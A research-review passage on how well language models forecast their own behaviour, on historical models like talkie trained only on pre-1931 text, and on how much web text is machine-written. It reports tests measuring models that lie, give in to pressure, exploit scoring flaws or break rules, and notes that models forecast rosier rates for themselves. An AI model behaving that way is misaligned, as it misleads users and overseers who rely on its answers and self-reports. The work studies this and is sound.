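To test whether the explanations contain self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same judgment. The average gain for each family was between 30.2% and 35.9% with the model's own explanation, and between 28.0% and 33.2% with the substitute. The model's own explanation gave a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

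A substitute explanation therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit came from having a plausible reason for the judgment, which another model could supply just as well. The rest may be self-knowledge. Some of it could come from reasoning the model wrote before answering, but the Gemma models, which do not reason this way, also had an advantage.

A model's explanation of its choice can also mislead predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An explanation led all five predictors to the wrong forecast in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

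In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, by contrast, untrained models' explanations of their own behavior did not help outside predictors. That study used unusual behavior in open-ended conversations, where the cause may be a single phrase in a long prompt. A judgment about a patient depends on a short list of features, so an explanation is more likely to name the right one.

### Forecasting from other models' behavior

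A forecast can also be based on what other models do in the same situation instead of on the target's statements. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared the two approaches on nine tests of behavior, including giving in to pressure, lying and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. Each test has many conditions. In the test of giving in to pressure, each condition is an MMLU subject, and the forecast is how often the model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They scored the forecasts by the correlation between forecast and measured rates across the conditions.

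In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was given the exact test questions and asked to forecast its own rates. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates, while the average of the other models' measured rates had a correlation of 0.37 with them. When Llama was given only a description of the test, it forecast 0% for every subject.

The difference was larger across all the tests and 12 model configurations, some of which were the same model with and without reasoning. No forecast in the table involved changing a model's weights.

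| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own forecast, with its record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's own forecast, with the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's forecast, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's forecast for "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | 0.28 |
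| Other models' forecasts about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models' forecasts appear to reflect some information about how AI assistants behave, but little about how they differ from each other. Naming the model in the question mainly made the forecast more favorable. On tests that measure the rate of harmful behavior, models given only a description of the situation forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

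The high correlation in the last row implies that much of what can be predicted about a model is common to many models. If a subject makes most of them give in, it will probably make the next one give in too. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much is left over with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the target model's behavior and other models' average behavior, and c is the highest correlation a forecast could reach given the measurement noise. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the model-specific share is 0.44. Estimates of this share ranged from about 0.04 on a test of factual ability, where models find the same subjects difficult, to about 0.97 on tests of whether an AI agent breaks the rules it has been given. On one of those rule-breaking tests, the average of other models had a correlation of −0.09 with the target, so it did not help predict the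 target's behavior.

An ordinary next-token predictor is most likely to get right the parts of a decision that models have in common. The probability it gives to "yes" reflects what it would write in the same position, much as the last row of the table uses what other models did. The table suggests that models do worse when asked to give a forecast in words. However, the last row averages many responses from several models, so a single predictor's behavior would probably be a less reliable guide.

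Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The training improved the models' forecasts of the recorded behavior but also changed how they behaved, so some forecasts described the models as they had been before training. The gains did not carry over broadly to other tests, or from forecasts of single answers to forecasts of overall rates.

### New kinds of decision

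A useful forecast should also work when the decision takes a new form. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using a simple statistical model as the predictor instead of a language model. They asked nine language models about cases from three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce a higher result. Each model gave 16 responses per case, some of which were probability estimates and the rest decisions.

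The statistical model assumes that all 16 responses reflect one number, z, which represents how likely the language model considers the event. If τ is the probability at which the instructions call for action, the chance that the model acts is

logit p(act) = α + β · (logit z − logit τ)

where logit z is the logarithm of z / (1 − z), α is a general tendency to act, and β measures how closely the model follows the threshold. Suppose α is 0, β is 5 and the threshold is one third. A model that considers the event 40% likely then acts about 81% of the time, and one that considers it 25% likely acts about 12% of the time.

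The researchers expressed the same threshold in three forms: by stating it, by counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or by offering a bet at two to one. They fitted α and β on two of the forms and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with three subject areas, and then combined the two tests. The forecasts were accurate in every test for the most capable models, with AUROCs close to 1. They were much less accurate for weaker models, partly because these models made different decisions under equivalent instructions. Many weaker models needed a higher probability to act when the decision was presented as a bet.

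The method transfers between decisions by the same language model, not between models. It is fitted separately to each model and needs some of that model's other responses to every new case. For the best models, though, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive value of all the other responses. Forecasting such a model's decision in a new form may therefore require asking it only one question.

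Reasoning makes a model's answers harder to predict, because a predictor given only the question can't determine which line of reasoning the model will take. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Forecasts of a model's decisions were generally better, sometimes much better, when they used responses that followed the same reasoning as the decision.

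## Whether any test has used a predictor trained only on human text

If a model trained partly on chatbot text predicts another model well, the reason may be its training on human writing or only its training on machine text. A test can separate these explanations only if the predictor's training text excludes the output of language models.

### When the usual predictors' training text ends

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so text collected before then contains very little chatbot writing. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) dates GPT-2's training text to 2019 at the latest. The Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models, came out at the end of 2020. Llama-2's pretraining text ends in September 2022. FineWeb, a large public collection of filtered web pages, first appeared in 2024 and includes pages collected after ChatGPT's release. Luo and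 colleagues date Qwen3-4B's training text to 2025 at the latest.

GPT-2, Pythia and the base version of Llama-2 were trained almost entirely on human text, although the web already held machine translations, automated reports and some output from earlier language models. Training on chatbot output cannot explain GPT-2's lower perplexity on most machine text or Llama-2-7B's success in predicting its chat version. But none of these models has a counterpart of the same design whose training data included a known amount of machine text, so the experiments do not show how much such text would have helped.

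### How much of the web is machine text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected between 2019 and August 2026. The study ran the classifier Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on the English ones, then corrected the results for each detector's misses and false alarms. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from the same archive and reported the share flagged without correcting it.

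Two other estimates cover only new text. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied newly published websites by applying a version of Pangram to monthly samples from the Internet Archive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite, based on 55,400 web addresses from Common Crawl.

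| Estimate | Text counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, every language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
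| Graphite | New English articles | Since early 2025 | About 50% |

The first five rows include text that AI only edited, while Graphite counts articles that are primarily AI-generated.

The estimates for new text range from a third to a half, but the two estimates for all English pages differ by a factor of three, even though both used the same archive and main detector. The correction for missed AI text may explain part of the difference. Visokay and colleagues also scored only each page's main text and left out pages where that text was under 500 characters, while Bestvater and colleagues scored the full body text, including menus and notices that could make AI writing harder to detect. Nobody has measured how much each choice affects the estimates.

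The Pew Research Center reports that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably in error. Only 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date, so the 35% figure describes an unusual subset. The corrected estimate of 24% has a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which probably understates the uncertainty. For 2019, when the true share must have been close to zero, the same method gives 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site is.

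The share of AI text in a model's training data may be quite different. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, 11.6% of pages from the most connected, and about 6% of pages from educational and government domains. A developer who prefers established sites will collect less of it, but many developers add machine-written text deliberately.

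Even the lowest estimate weakens the evidence from new models. By the mixture bound, a predictor needs only 3.3 bits to identify a source with a weight of 10%. Models also learn particular habits from newer training text. On dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "testament", rose from 11.9 to 26.0 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. A predictor trained on these pages has learned directly from examples of the kind of added habit that most increases the prediction error of a model trained only on human text.

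### Talkie and its twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model that avoids chatbot text by training only on English text published before 1931. The base model has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a dataset of web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. They offer the twin on their Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, for controlled comparisons.

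All of talkie's training text came from physical documents, so software had to transcribe it. Varnum and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, note that the developers avoided modern transcription systems based on language models, which can insert present-day facts. This precaution matters even more for a predictor trained only on human text, because those systems would also add machine-written words to the training data.

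The older software makes many mistakes, such as "^he people" for "the people". With the same amount of computation, models trained on its transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie may therefore predict chatbot text less well than its twin partly because its training text contained transcription errors.

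Some later text also got past the date filter. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues found similar leaks in TypewriterLM, their own model with a 1913 cutoff, and traced two to volumes of long-running series that the library catalog had dated by the year the series began. Such leaks are a serious problem when testing whether a model can foresee historical events, but they matter much less here because people wrote the books of the 1940s and 1950s too. Only leaked text from the last few years could contain chatbot writing.

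Talkie's chat version is unsuitable as a human-only predictor because Claude models were used to train it. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, which would have kept it human-only. They then trained it towards the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred, and finally on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version showed the influence by writing in lists after this training. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, is interested in models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text, and concludes that the base model qualifies but the chat model does not.

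### Separating the era from the author

A chatbot's answer about mortgages differs from talkie's training text both because a machine wrote it and because it is about the present. Mentions of credit scores and online applications would be hard for talkie to predict whether a person or a machine wrote them.

The era alone measurably affects a historical model's loss. Levine and colleagues computed talkie's loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues used events from Wikipedia timelines and found a similar rise in three historical models around their cutoff dates. The loss of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed nearly flat.

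Old-fashioned style matters independently of subject. Luo and colleagues took HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending to an everyday scene, and kept only scenes on fairly timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite those scenes in old-fashioned prose.

| Model | Timeless subjects, modern prose | Claude's old-fashioned version |
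|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie (text before 1931) | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (text to 1900) | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The historical models did at least as well on Claude's prose as on the modern version, so machine authorship did not prevent them from picking the right ending. Talkie's small gain was not statistically significant. The test shows only which of several endings a model ranks highest, not how much probability it gives to each.

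A comparison with the twin could remove much of the effect of the era. Researchers would have people and chatbots answer the same modern questions, then measure both models' losses on both sets of answers:

effect of author = (talkie's loss − twin's loss on machine text) − (talkie's loss − twin's loss on human text)

Suppose talkie's loss is 0.25 bits per character higher than its twin's on the human answers and 0.30 higher on the machine answers. The 0.25 bits would reflect the era and poor transcription of talkie's training text, and the extra 0.05 would be the estimated effect of machine authorship. This assumes that the era raises talkie's loss by the same amount on both sets of answers, which may be false if chatbots use fewer modern expressions than people do. A small effect would also prove little, because most of FineWeb predates ChatGPT and the twin was therefore trained on only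 a limited amount of machine text.

Some lesser-known models avoid most of the problem. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate version for each yearly training cutoff from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Researchers built them mainly for financial forecasting, where the training data must not include anything from after the forecast date. A version that ends in 2021 would include modern vocabulary but almost no chatbot text, while the 2024 version would include some. If the later version predicted both better but improved more on chatbot answers than on human answers to the same questions, exposure to machine text would be a likely reason.

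### The nearest existing tests

No one appears to have published a measurement of the loss of talkie, or any other historical model, on chatbot text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its benchmark has 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930, such as what an Indian historian might have written about education in 1922. Each question has at least one authentic answer from the period and several wrong ones, many of them written by language models. In one version of the test, a model answers correctly if it assigns the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

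Talkie was right more often than its twin when filling in missing text (39.5% against 18.2%), writing a passage to fit a context (24.9% against 13.6%) and answering knowledge and inference questions (44.0% against 34.1%). To obtain these figures, Underwood and colleagues had to compute talkie's probabilities for machine-written answers. But the results show only how often talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability, and the machine-written answers differ from authentic ones in correctness and period style as well as authorship.

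On the questions with the most room for interpretation, answers written by language models scored higher than the authentic one 55% of the time, compared with 37% for wrong answers taken from real sources. This fits the usual finding that machine text is easy to predict. However, the rates combine talkie's results with those of modern models, which may simply score modern prose higher. Researchers could get a first indication of whether talkie shows the same pattern by grouping its existing scores by who wrote each answer.

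Underwood and colleagues also tested talkie as a generator. They trained a classifier to distinguish authentic historical prose from language models' imitations, then used it to score each model's answers from 0 to 100 for how human they seemed. Talkie's base model scored 32.6, not far above GPT-5.6's 28.7. A model trained only on human text can apparently still produce some of the marks of machine writing, so those marks need not come from training on chatbot output. The result is tentative because the classifier's training examples included talkie's own imitations, and Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the score much weight.

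*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) describes a smaller historical model, GPT-1914, trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It has the same design and number of parameters (774 million) as GPT-2 Large, so the two could be compared by having each score the same machine text. However, they differ in the amount of training as well as the date of the training text.

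### A clean test

A conclusive test would need two base models with the same design, tokens and amount of training. Model A would learn only from human text, such as web pages collected before 2021. Model B would learn from the same documents, but with a known share, perhaps 10%, replaced by machine-written ones on the same subjects. These replacements should come from different generators than the ones in the test. Otherwise B might do well because it had learned one chatbot's habits rather than how to predict machine text in general.

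The test passages need known authors. Choosing passages with a detector such as Binoculars would bias the result, since Binoculars identifies machine text by how well the Falcon models predict it. The human passages should date from 2021 or 2022, after A's training data ends but before chatbots. Each generator and both predictors would receive the same question or opening that the human writer had.

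A test needs several generators because they differ so much. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ten models wrote books by the same procedure. Each made an outline, then wrote one segment at a time from the outline, the previous segment and a running summary. The books' average perplexity ranged from 18.9 to 40.6 across the models, compared with 31.4 for 100 human books, and three models scored above the human figure. A test with only one generator could have found machine text either easier or harder to predict than human text, depending on the model. In a procedure like this, the predictor would also need the outline and summary to have the same information as the generator.

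Some of the generators should have public weights so that researchers can compute their entropy. Comparing a base model with its chatbot and reasoning versions would show which stage of training makes the text harder to predict. Sampling at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, would separate the effect of post-training from that of sampling settings.

Suppose the chatbot's entropy is 1.5 bits per token, A's loss on its text is 2.3 and B's is 1.8. A's excess loss is then 0.8 bits and B's is 0.3, so machine text in pretraining reduced the excess loss by 0.5 bits. The comparison should also include both models' losses on the human passages, because B may have become worse at predicting human text.

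The researchers would then fine-tune copies of A on growing amounts of one generator's text, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, and test them on new passages. If L(n) is the loss after n tokens of extra training and H is the generator's entropy, the share of the excess loss that training has removed is

R(n) = (L(0) − L(n)) / (L(0) − H)

If A's loss falls from 2.3 to 1.7 bits, R is 0.75. Even if H is unknown, at least 0.6 bits of the original loss were avoidable. As a control, other copies of A should train on the same amount of human text about the same subjects.

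Some improvement is almost certain, because draft models predicted their targets better after training on the targets' output. The test would measure how much a human-only model improves and how much text that requires.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A's excess loss is small and close to B's | Human text alone teaches a model nearly everything it needs to predict machine text |
| A's excess loss is large at first but small after a page | In-context adaptation can replace most of the extra training |
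| A's excess loss stays large, but a million tokens of machine text remove most of it | Machine text differs from human writing in a limited set of habits that are easy to learn |
| The excess loss falls slowly, over hundreds of millions of tokens | Machine text has many regularities that human writing does not teach |
| Human text on the same subjects helps just as much | The difficulty came from the subject, not the author |
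| Much of the excess loss remains after further training stops helping | The predictor is too small, or the generator used information the predictor cannot see |

If the excess loss were small on the base model's text but large on text from the chatbot built from it, that would suggest post-training caused the increase.

### The reverse question

Researchers studying *model collapse* examine how training on machine text affects a model's prediction of human text. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare content disappears first and later models get worse and worse at predicting the original human text.

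The earlier three-word example shows how this can happen. People use the words with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chatbot uses them with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. A new model that learns the chatbot's probabilities exactly will have an excess loss of 0.36 bits on human text, compared with 0.29 bits on chatbot text for a model that learns the human probabilities. If the chatbot's sampling settings cut off the third word, the new model's training data will contain no examples of it, and the model's loss could be extremely high whenever a person uses that word.

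Including human text in the training data limits the damage from training on machine text. If people wrote half of the examples, a model that cannot tell the two sources apart will learn probabilities of 0.65, 0.225 and 0.125, and its excess loss on human text will be only 0.07 bits. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models avoided collapse when machine text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it.

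The web is closer to this second case because old pages remain and, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate, roughly three quarters of crawlable pages still show no AI writing. They add that the risk depends on how developers weight web text in training. Full collapse has so far appeared in experiments that deliberately train models on their predecessors' output, but a gradual loss of rare words and styles would be harder to notice.
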